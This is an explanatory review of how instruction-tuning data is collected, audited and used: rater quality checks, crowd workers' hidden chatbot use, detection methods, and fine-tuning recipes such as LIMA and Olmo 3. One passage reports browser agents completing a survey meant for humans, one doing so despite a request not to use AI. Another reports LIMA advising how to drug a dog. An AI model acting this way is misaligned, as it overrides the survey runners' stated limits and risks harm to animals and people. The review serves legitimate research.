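A test needs at least 13 known-answer items to keep the chances of passing a pure guesser and of failing a competent rater both below 5%. A rater who guesses on four pairs in ten and is otherwise competent is much harder to detect, getting 74% right and passing the 13-item test 55% of the time. Distinguishing this person from a fully competent rater requires roughly 60 items. If one pair in ten is a known-answer item, that means about 600 ratings, and even the 13-item test requires about 130. The raters of HelpSteer3-Preference averaged only about 19 to 32 ratings each. At one in ten, they would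 have seen two or three known-answer items, too few to detect even a pure guesser.

An audit of ordinary pairs is less efficient still, because people reasonably disagree about them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the probability that a rater agrees with an expert as

(1 + cη) / 2,

where η is the share of pairs that the rater treats carefully, with coin tosses for the rest. The number c measures how clear the pairs are. If careful raters and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring the same answer, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a guesser 50%. Telling them apart with 5% errors takes about 420 pairs.

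Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the auditor knows exactly how people in general would split on every pair. The auditor still needed 100 to 500 pairs per rater to detect partial carelessness with tolerable error in three of four public datasets. Far fewer were enough in the fourth, where most choices were clear. Auditing every rater weekly on this scale would take so much expert work that a company might as well have the experts do the rating.

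### How OpenAssistant moderated its volunteers

OpenAssistant could not test and train 13,500 volunteers, so it had them check one another. Kilcher and colleagues explain that the website withheld a large part of the points for a contribution until other volunteers had judged it. An answer gained points if they ranked it highly and did not consider it spam, and lost points if they voted it down. This rewarded quality over volume, as far as other volunteers could recognise quality.

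When several people marked a message as spam, the site removed it automatically. Messages labelled as hate speech, sexual content, personal information or the wrong language went to a human moderator instead. Moderators also had a private leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, so a few moderators could look first at the people most likely to be causing trouble. They could delete one message or everything a user had written. The project kept deleted messages but left them out of the training data.

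The guidelines forbade pasting from ChatGPT, and the team banned people it caught doing so and deleted their contributions. The team also searched for stock phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages with them. This search only catches people who paste without reading. It may also have removed some honest work, because the guidelines told volunteers playing the assistant to warn users on risky topics that a language model can be wrong. Kilcher and colleagues accept that some ChatGPT text probably remains.

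To test the moderation, they ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for offensive content, on 3,422 deleted and 71,359 retained messages in five languages. Deleted messages scored higher in all six of its categories, including these:

| Average score | Deleted | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.97% | 0.57% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.18% |
| Attack on an identity | 0.65% | 0.12% |

Moderators therefore removed more of the offensive material. But even deleted messages have low scores, so most of them were probably not offensive. Some may have contained factual or grammatical mistakes, and others were harmless replies that the site had to delete along with the message they answered. Detoxify does not measure accuracy or originality, so the comparison can't show whether moderators caught wrong, copied or machine-written answers, or how many of these are still in the dataset.

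### Undisclosed use of language models

A chatbot's answer can pass most of the usual checks because it is fluent, often good, and not copied from any source that a text search would find. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked Prolific workers to summarise medical abstracts. The summaries that looked machine-written kept more of the essential keywords than the others (40% against 31%), but they were much more alike. A builder who hires many writers to get varied text therefore gets less variety when they use chatbots. Databricks also had a legal reason to keep chatbot text out of Dolly.

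Language models can influence ratings as well. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed a language model's suggested labels to some of 410 crowd workers doing subjective tasks. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster, and workers followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. If raters secretly consult a model, their ratings are likely to shift towards its answers too.

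#### How common it is

Estimates vary enormously. For an early one, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) had MTurk workers summarise abstracts, and combined keystroke records with a classifier, a program that judges whether a text is machine-written. The later Prolific study used a similar classifier, trained on summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries by OpenAI's models. Xu and Malkin asked people for their views on drones and privacy, and looked for copying and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues observed use more directly, by matching chat histories donated by 408 people, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of their work on Prolific.

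| Study | Platform and task | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, summaries, 2023 | Keystrokes and classifier | 33–46% of workers |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, summaries, 2023 | Classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, opinion survey, 2025 | Copy-paste records and admissions | 83.7% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, opinion survey, 2025 | Copy-paste records and admissions | 8% of participants |
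| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 712,930 submissions of all kinds, 2022–2026 | Donated chat histories | 1.0% of submissions |

The 1% and 33% figures can both be right because the tasks differ. Summarising a medical paper is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, while much research work consists of short questionnaires. Writing demonstrations is more like summarising, so the rate of chatbot use is probably well above 1%. The 1% figure may be too low because it leaves out other chatbots, which most of the donors used, or too high because the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

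About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the share of submissions that used ChatGPT falls to 0.4%. A dataset builder therefore gains more by tracking each worker across many tasks than by judging each answer separately. Text checks alone are not enough, because about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers.

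#### What researchers do about it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written responses. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey, and the 44% is a share of researchers, not of responses. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey.

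The 44 relied on these signs, among others:

| Sign | Researchers |
|---|---|
| A writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Strong similarity between different workers' answers | 14 |
| Leftover formatting marks | 14 |
| The worker said so | 9 |
| An automatic detector | 5 |

Speed is a good reason to suspect carelessness but a doubtful sign of chatbot use, given how long Xu and Malkin's suspects took.

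Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions. Warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19) were more common than blocking copy and paste (10). When they suspected a response, 25 excluded it, 12 kept it with a label, 11 set it aside for separate analysis, and 6 kept it without any special treatment. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and 7 withheld payment, while 13 took no action against anyone.

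#### Why a detector cannot settle a single case

Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written answers and 5% of human ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are machine-written, it flags 270 of them and 35 human ones, so 89% of the flagged answers are machine-written. If only 10 are machine-written, it flags 9 of them and about 50 human ones, so 15% of the flagged answers are machine-written.

The same detector can still estimate the total well, because its errors are predictable in bulk:

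machine-written share = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

If the detector flags 30.5% of the answers, the corrected estimate is 30%. The Prolific summary study made a similar correction, which raised its estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%.

In practice, nobody knows how often detectors of machine-written text will be wrong on a new task. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that detectors get much worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects, and that text written jointly by a person and a model is even harder to detect. Style is also weak evidence of machine writing, since Databricks employees wrote like ChatGPT without using it.

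Copy-paste records are more informative, but they aren't proof. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. The rules were strict because 31% of responses involved some copying or pasting. They could still flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor, and they would miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer. An odd question can add a clue. Most suspected chatbot users described the shape of a red ball as a sphere, while most others called it round or a circle.

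#### Asking people not to

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested ways to prevent LLM use, with 720 Prolific workers in nine groups. With no precautions, the classifier estimated LLM use at 27.6%. Directly asking workers not to use ChatGPT, combined with showing the abstract as an image or blocking copy and paste, cut this to about 16%. Asking them to use their own words made no reliable difference. Among summaries that seemed human-written, those from workers given the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's keywords, so the request may have made honest work slightly worse.

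Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot, and 29% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Blocking pasting also removes the best evidence of who is using a chatbot.

AI agents that operate a web browser could replace the contributor. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three such agents to fill in the survey 90 times each. Google's Gemini always refused, Anthropic's Claude completed it 35 times and Perplexity's agent 28 times. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent completed it seven times. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent stated that an AI had filled it in. Asking whether AI was used is therefore worthwhile, though it may not work if someone tells the agent to lie.

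### Scoring raters by what they add to a model's answers

Detectors that read text don't work on ratings. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, test whether a rater's choices help predict other raters' choices beyond what a model's choices already predict. Measuring agreement between raters isn't enough, because two people who copy the same chatbot agree almost perfectly.

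The builder first has a language model label the items. Then, among items to which the model gave the same label,

score = (how often the rater matches a colleague on the same item) − (how often the rater's choice on one item matches the colleague's choice on a different item).

Suppose the model chose answer A over answer B in 100 pairs. Careful people would prefer A in 70 of them and B in the other 30. Each careful rater matches these preferences 90% of the time, independently of the others.

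| Rater, compared with a careful colleague | Match on same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Copies the model | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The copier chooses A every time, so they match a colleague equally often whether or not the colleague was rating the same pair. When the rating scale has more than two options, the method uses the data to determine which combinations of ratings count as a match.

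The method assumes that people are the authority on the question and that the items are of a similar kind. It also assumes that, after accounting for the builder's model labels, two careful people's answers have more in common than a person's and a chatbot's, or two chatbots'. In Zhang and colleagues' data, this last assumption generally held when the builder and the cheats used the same model. A builder who doesn't know which model the cheats use can repeat the calculation with several and take each rater's lowest score. The guarantee covers people who are careful on some items and copy or guess on the rest, but not those who form an opinion and then blend it with the model's.

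For the test, the team replaced some of the raters in existing datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. Up to 20% of raters were of each type. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling original raters from cheats, where 0.5 means guessing:

| Method | MultiPref, average | MultiPref, worst tenth of trials | Toxicity labels, average |
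|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 or less | 0.60 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 or less | 0.85 |
| The new score without the model's labels | 0.70 | 0.43 or less | 0.89 |
| The new score | 0.85 | 0.77 or less | 0.91 |

The advantage was large for preferences and small for toxicity. The older methods also worked well when few raters copied a model, or when each copied a different one. Real cheats may behave less predictably than simulated ones. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheat, possibly because they were careless or had difficult items, but a sincere rater with unusual tastes would also score low. A low score is therefore a better reason to review someone's work than to dismiss them.

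### Paying raters by monitored quality

Liu and colleagues look for a way to make carefulness pay. They replace the expensive expert audit with repeated items: the rater judges some pairs twice without being told, and the builder counts how often the two choices match. In their model, the probability of a match is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where η is again the share of pairs treated carefully, and δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater matches 99% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of pairs 89%, and a guesser 50%. These gaps are much wider than in the expert audit, and they don't depend on whether the rater shares the expert's taste.

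The check depends heavily on δ being small. In the experiment where ten people judged the same pairs three days apart, the choices they called slight preferences were very inconsistent, so honest raters could fail on close pairs. The check also misses raters who take consistent shortcuts. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times, and someone who asks the same chatbot twice usually will too. Zhang and colleagues' score is better suited to catching the chatbot user.

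The matches can then determine pay. Under a bonus contract, the rater earns a fixed bonus if, say, at least 45 of 50 repeated pairs match. Under a linear contract, pay rises with every match. Liu and colleagues assume that raters choose how careful to be, that each further improvement costs at least as much effort as the last, and that raters dislike uncertain pay. The builder therefore has to pay extra to make up for the risk of bad luck. The team measured how far each contract leaves the builder from an ideal in which it could observe carefulness directly. With n repeated items, this loss shrinks in proportion to

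- 1/√(n log n) for the bonus;
- 1/n for linear pay.

Increasing the number of repeated items from 50 to 200 cuts the loss to about 43% of its earlier value under the bonus and to 25% under linear pay. No contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than linear pay does. This result assumes that raters can vary how careful they are by small degrees. If they could choose only between a few distinct levels, the bonus would be better, because the builder would only have to tell those levels apart.

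The team's simulations followed these rates. Checking raters with repeated items usually left the builder better off than checking them with expert audits, especially on a dataset where most preferences were close to even. But no paid raters took part, so it is unknown whether real people would respond to such contracts as the model predicts, or would learn to recognise the repeated pairs.

### Do pay and working conditions matter?

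There is little direct evidence that badly paid, rushed workers produce worse data. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, better-paid tasks had more ChatGPT use, even after adjusting for how long they took. Better-paid tasks may demand more writing, so this doesn't mean that higher pay encourages cheating. The number of tasks a worker completed in a day made no detectable difference to ChatGPT use.

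Pay can't explain the gap in suspected AI use between MTurk and Prolific in Xu and Malkin's study, because both groups received $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. On Prolific, a ten-minute version at the same hourly rate produced no more suspected use than the short one. These results don't show what would happen at $5 an hour, or after six hours of rating. Some OpenAssistant contributors pasted text from ChatGPT even though they were unpaid volunteers.

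A few of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues thought that fair pay, meaningful tasks and enough time reduce the use of language models. The team lists the effect of working conditions as a question for future research. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning raters to different pay rates and shift lengths, then comparing their accuracy on known-answer items.

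Withholding pay from people suspected of using AI is hard to justify when a detector may be wrong about most of the people it flags. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, regardless of any suspicions. A dataset builder can do the same and still exclude doubtful answers.

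## How are open models fine-tuned on these datasets, and how many examples do they need?

About a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations can turn a strong pretrained model into a passable assistant. The fully open models of 2025 and 2026 train on millions of examples, only a small part of them written by people. The number depends mostly on what the examples are meant to teach, because a model picks up an assistant's manner quickly but needs far more data to learn mathematics, code and tool use. The training steps are much the same at either scale.

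### Splitting and choosing the records

Before training, the builder holds back some records for testing. A random 5% works for Dolly, but OpenAssistant threads from the same tree share messages, so each tree and its preference pairs have to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. For example, all four threads in the nine-message sourdough tree begin with the same request, so if three of them are used for training, the fourth is a poor test.

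Questions from public benchmarks can also turn up in the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the weights, data and code. The team broke each test question into overlapping runs of eight words or symbols and removed training records that matched at least half of a question's runs, with exceptions for stock phrases. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search for a Swiss family of open models, against 595 benchmarks. The search flagged 9,114 records in one multilingual dataset. The team checked 100 by hand and estimated that about 71% were translated test questions.

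When a request has several answers, the builder must also decide which ones to train on. In the sourdough tree, keeping only the top-ranked answer at each step leaves one of the four threads, while keeping the top two leaves all four. Kilcher and colleagues trained models both ways.

### One record, from template to loss

A language model reads a single stream of tokens, so the builder has to mark where each speaker starts and stops. A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers for this. Here is a very short record in a simple template, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token:

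| Position | Content | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens the user's turn | No |
| 2–6 | Can you freeze rice? | No |
| 7 | Marker that closes the user's turn | No |
| 8 | Marker that opens the assistant's turn | No |
| 9–14 | Yes, in small portions. | Yes |
| 15 | Marker that closes the assistant's turn | Yes |

The last column is the loss mask, which the computer stores as eight zeros and seven ones. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and each of the six tokens after it 0.9, the average loss is (0.693 + 6 × 0.105) / 7 ≈ 0.19. The probabilities it gives the user's words don't affect this average. In a longer thread, the mask has ones for every assistant turn and zeros for every user turn.

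The training loss must include the marker that ends each response, or the model won't learn to stop. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a new marker for this purpose because the one that ends documents in pretraining might already carry other meanings.

Anyone who uses the trained model has to apply the same template it was trained with, and small mismatches can cause problems. Xu and colleagues dropped the last training stage from their 70-billion-parameter model because it seemed to damage the model's mathematics. After the release, they found that the problem came from two stages using different settings for the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Training was stable once they corrected the settings.

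### How long the run takes

In each training step, the model processes a batch of records and the program adjusts the weights once. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, trained on Dolly and several other datasets with 32 records per batch and three passes through the data. Those settings give an estimate for 15,000 demonstrations, if the average request has 100 tokens and the average answer 200:

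- holding out 5% leaves 14,250 records;
- one pass covers 14,250 × 300 ≈ 4.3 million tokens, of which about 2.9 million count towards the loss;
- one pass takes 14,250 / 32 ≈ 446 steps;
- three passes take about 1,340 steps and 12.8 million tokens.

Many training programs pack short records end to end to fill long sequences. At the 16,384-token length that Xu and colleagues used, the 14,250 records would fill only about 261 sequences, so one pass at 32 sequences per batch would take nine steps. A builder who copies a batch size from another recipe should check whether it counts records or packed sequences.

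The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. *WildTrace* (2026) gives the settings for repeating Olmo 3's instruction tuning on its 7-billion-parameter model, and the other teams report their own:

| Run | Demonstrations | Passes | Batch | Starting or peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 65 billion parameters | 1,000 | 15 | 32 records | 0.00001 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, several sizes | 1,000 to 326,000 | 3 | 32 records | 0.00005 |
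| *WildTrace*, 7 billion | About 2.15 million | 2 | Not given | 0.00008 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 3.7 million, plus images and speech | Not given | 256 packed sequences | 0.00006 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | 3.7 million, plus images and speech | Not given | 1,024 packed sequences | 0.00001 |

LIMA and the larger Apertus model were trained at the lowest learning rates, but large models aren't always trained at low rates. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.00005 for all their models, including one with 70 billion parameters. No formula gives the best value, so Ettinger and colleagues tried several. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, they then merged two models trained at different rates, using a weighted average of their parameters.

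### Training all the weights or a small added set

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the tuned layer uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. Ghosh and colleagues used rank 8 and saw no substantial change at ranks from 2 to 32.

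### Deciding when to stop

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out records would have misled Zhou and colleagues, much as it would have misled the InstructGPT team. As training went on, their model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers went up. They chose a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth passes by reading the model's answers to 50 requests.

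Ettinger and colleagues combine benchmark scores with what they call "vibe tests", in which the team tries each candidate model on a set of questions. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, the team almost always preferred a model with shorter answers. They chose it for its usability, even though it scored lower on mathematics.

### How ratings enter the training

Filtering is the simplest use of ratings, since it changes only which demonstrations the model imitates. Developers can also use ratings to train a reward model. Kilcher and colleagues trained one to score the last reply in a conversation, using pairs from the volunteers' merged rankings, and then used it for RLHF.

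The third use is DPO, which compares the language model during training with a frozen copy from before. Let g be the change in an answer's log-probability, meaning the current model's value minus the copy's. For each pair,

loss = −log σ(β × (g_preferred − g_rejected)).

Before training, both changes in log-probability are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability then rises from −40 to −38 and the rejected answer's falls from −42 to −45. The difference between the changes is 5, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. The loss also falls if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more.

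Published values of β can look very different depending on whether each log-probability is divided by the answer's length. Xu and colleagues did this in one run with a β of 25, which for answers of 250 tokens has the same effect as a β of 0.1 without the division. DPO runs tend to be short and use low learning rates. *WildTrace* made one pass through Olmo 3's preference pairs at a learning rate of 0.000001, an eightieth of the rate it used for demonstrations.

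### What OpenAssistant and Dolly achieved

These are some of the results that Kilcher and colleagues published in 2023, with ChatGPT for comparison:

| Model | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (code) | Average of seven standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B before tuning | – | – | – | 72.29 |
| Falcon-40B, top-ranked threads only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 74.04 |
| Falcon-40B, mixed data | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 74.40 |
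| LLaMA-30B, SFT | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 68.03 |
| LLaMA-30B, RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 68.51 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 | – |

The Vicuna Elo ranking comes from a language model that judges pairs of answers. The Falcon model trained on top-ranked threads led the mixed-data one by 139 points, which under the usual Elo formula means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−139/400)) = 69%. The judge also ranked the top-ranked-threads model above ChatGPT. On OpenAI Evals, a collection of general tests, the order reversed and ChatGPT was far ahead of both.

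The mixed data contained 88,407 records. About half came from OpenAssistant (29,899) and Dolly (14,250), and the rest included conversations with ChatGPT, code and school mathematics, which probably helped with tasks that have checkable answers. But the mixture also included second-ranked answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering by rank. Kilcher and colleagues thought that either the automatic tests were unsuitable or the datasets taught different abilities, though both could be true.

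The paper reports consistent gains over the pretrained models, but one version of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model averaged 60.28 on the standard tests after tuning and 60.33 before it. These scores are practically equal, which is acceptable for a dataset meant to teach conversation.

Reinforcement learning raised LLaMA-30B's Elo score by 89 points but lowered its code score from 0.20 to 0.15. InstructGPT's gains had been larger and more uniform. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that the difference is at least partly because OpenAI's contractors ranked answers written by the SFT model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by people. A reward model trained on human answers learns which human mistakes matter, but during reinforcement learning it has to score a model's answers, which contain different kinds of mistakes.

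The team planned to test this by collecting rankings of its own model's answers. Xu and colleagues have since published indirect evidence for the same explanation. They applied DPO to one SFT model in two ways. With a fixed set of answer pairs written by 24 other models, its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, went from 80.2 to 80.0. With pairs sampled from the model itself during training, it reached 86.1. The evidence is only indirect because the explanation is about human rankings, while language models judged the answers in both runs, and the two runs used different judges.

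Databricks trained Dolly 2.0 on Dolly's 15,000 records. In the model card, it warned that the model was not state of the art and struggled with complicated sentences, programming, mathematics, dates, factual accuracy and lists of a set length, among other things. The model had also lost some abilities of the pretrained Pythia model, such as writing well-formatted letters.

### The case for a thousand examples

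Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with users. If this is right, a small dataset should be enough, and the weak results from 15,000 records may not be due to the dataset's size.

They tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations:

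| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

People wrote most of this text, but only the last 200 answers were new. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but contain about half of all answer tokens, while the researchers' own answers contain about 10%. If every answer token counts equally in the loss, much of the training was on how-to articles.

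Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 requests. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

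The team looked for the reason using a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by 0.5 points. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than the same number of how-to questions from wikiHow, though the two sites also differ in other ways. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold made no difference. This test added more of the same kind of text, so it doesn't show whether a broader collection would have helped.

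Adding a few examples of a kind the dataset lacks can have a large effect. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations included no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in 10 test dialogues. A new model trained on the same demonstrations plus 30 dialogues failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

Meta reached a less extreme conclusion with Llama 2 in 2023, finding that tens of thousands of high-quality demonstrations were enough. It stopped collecting them at 27,540 and then put most of its human effort into comparisons of answers.

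Another 2023 study, by the team behind the Tülu models, compared existing datasets. According to NLP News's summary, combining several datasets gave the best average performance, and stronger pretrained models made stronger assistants. This is consistent with LIMA, whose builders also wanted variety. A thousand examples may be enough for a model that learned a great deal in pretraining, but the study's results make any single number hard to defend.

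### What small sets leave out

LIMA mainly measured which of two answers people preferred. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test requests. Different people wrote the test requests and the training examples, but the two groups had talked enough to share some assumptions. In a sample of 50 test requests, 43 resembled a training example in format. On 20 requests that did not resemble any training example in format, 80% of answers still met the requirements, but this test was very small.

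Preference tests can also miss a model's lack of knowledge. In research described by NLP News, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to fool raters but did not match its factual accuracy. Similarly, the Falcon model scored above ChatGPT on Elo but far below it on OpenAI Evals.

LIMA is also weak on safety. Its training set had 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a request. The model handled 24 of 30 sensitive test requests safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain the dose. Zhou and colleagues say the model is less robust than a commercial product.

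Ghosh and colleagues examined what the training changes by comparing tuned models with their pretrained versions one token at a time. They had the tuned model write an answer, then checked how the pretrained model, given the same preceding text, ranked each token the tuned model had chosen. After LoRA training, the pretrained model would usually have chosen the same token, and the differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence. Full fine-tuning changed the choices throughout.

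With LoRA, training on more data made no significant difference to the models' scores. GPT-4 rated models trained on 1,000, 52,000 and 326,000 examples about the same on all five qualities it judged, including factual accuracy. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher for accuracy and helpfulness than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 326,000. The researchers traced some of the fully fine-tuned models' mistakes to words copied from training examples on similar subjects.

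They conclude that instruction tuning on open datasets doesn't add knowledge, and that full fine-tuning damages the knowledge a model already has. The first conclusion fits LIMA's hypothesis. The second may depend partly on their settings. They used the same learning rate for both methods, and it was five times LIMA's at the same batch size. A lower rate might have done less harm to the fully tuned models. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 also outperformed every model they trained, which they attribute to RLHF or to better and larger data. The limits they found may therefore come from those datasets and settings, not from instruction tuning in general.

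### How much of the newest data did people write?

OpenAssistant's text is still in use, but in very small proportions:

| Text demonstrations | Total | From OpenAssistant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly | 2,152,112 | 7,132 | 0.33% |
| Olmo 3 Think (7 billion), which reasons first | 2,268,468 | 6,800, requests only | 0.30% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 3,707,851 | 7,028 | 0.19% |

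Both teams reused the selection made for Tülu 3, the 2024 recipe with about a million demonstrations. About 7,000 records would be 0.7% of that total. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues kept the volunteers' requests from these records but had the model DeepSeek R1 write new answers.

Olmo 3 Instruct also uses other sources that contain human writing, including 99,987 records from the volunteer project Aya and 89,981 from FLAN, the collection of converted older datasets. If people wrote all of the Aya answers, human-written answers from Aya and OpenAssistant make up 5% of the demonstrations, and FLAN brings the total to about 9%. Another 14% pair requests from real users in WildChat with answers from models. The human-written share is harder to work out for Apertus, because its sources include medical exam questions and other older datasets that mix human and machine text.

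Apertus's training data also includes 30,000 records with a human-written answer and a machine-generated request. Romansh, a Swiss national language, has six varieties that models tend to mix up. Xu and colleagues took 5,000 Romansh texts in each variety, used a program to translate them into German, and trained the model to translate the German back into Romansh. The model therefore learns from Romansh written by people. Any clumsy wording from the translation program is in the German request, which the mask excludes from the loss.

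Neither model family's DPO stage used answers rated by hand. Ettinger and colleagues either paired a large model's answers with a small model's or had GPT-4.1 pick the best and worst answers. Xu and colleagues also used a model as judge.

### What the larger mixtures add

To see what each kind of data contributes, Ettinger and colleagues started with a base of 100,000 demonstrations, added up to 100,000 of one kind, and trained an earlier Olmo model on the result:

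| Training data | Mathematics (MATH) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.6 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
| With mathematics | 14.2 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| With precise instructions | 7.9 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| With WildChat | 6.9 | 59.7 | 19.2 |
| With Aya | 6.9 | 60.3 | 4.9 |

Each of the first three additions clearly raised the score on its own subject, but the mathematics examples lowered the score on precise instructions by almost 8 points. Adding Aya made little difference, but it covers dozens of languages and these tests are in English. The mathematics score doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that instruction tuning teaches only style. The examples may have drawn out something the model had learned in pretraining, but a builder who wants the higher score still needs the examples.

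No published comparison removes OpenAssistant alone. In a similar test, the Olmo 3 Think team added it together with WildChat. The chat score rose from 19.0 to 38.5 and the score for following precise instructions rose from 35.7 to 48.8, but a code score fell from 35.4 to 28.7. DeepSeek R1 had written the answers, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the volunteers' own answers.

More data can also make a model worse, as Ettinger and colleagues found when they trained Olmo 3 Think further on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. Olmo 3 improved when they instead used those answers as the preferred halves of DPO pairs, with answers from a tiny Qwen model as the rejected halves. The contrast between the two answers seems to matter more than the quality of the better one. In tests on Olmo 3 Instruct, pairs from a pool of mostly strong models raised the average score from 51.9 to 55.4.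 Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4, and combining these pairs with the pairs of large-model and small-model answers raised it to 60.4.

The best number of preference pairs depended on the task. Scores for chat and logic puzzles stalled or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while a mathematics score was still rising. The team therefore treats the size of the preference dataset as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

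### Selecting examples

Because extra examples can be useless or harmful, researchers have looked for ways to choose them. Xu and colleagues use a trial model to decide which demonstrations should include worked reasoning. They give the model eight attempts at each request that has a checkable answer. If it succeeds at least once, they keep the request in the dataset without reasoning. If it fails all eight times, they add a verified chain of reasoning from a stronger model.

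About 99% of the instruction-following requests passed this test, compared with 12% to 38% in the mathematics sets, so the filter puts reasoning in the examples where the model needs it. The team had found that training on reasoning raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning got stuck in repetition.

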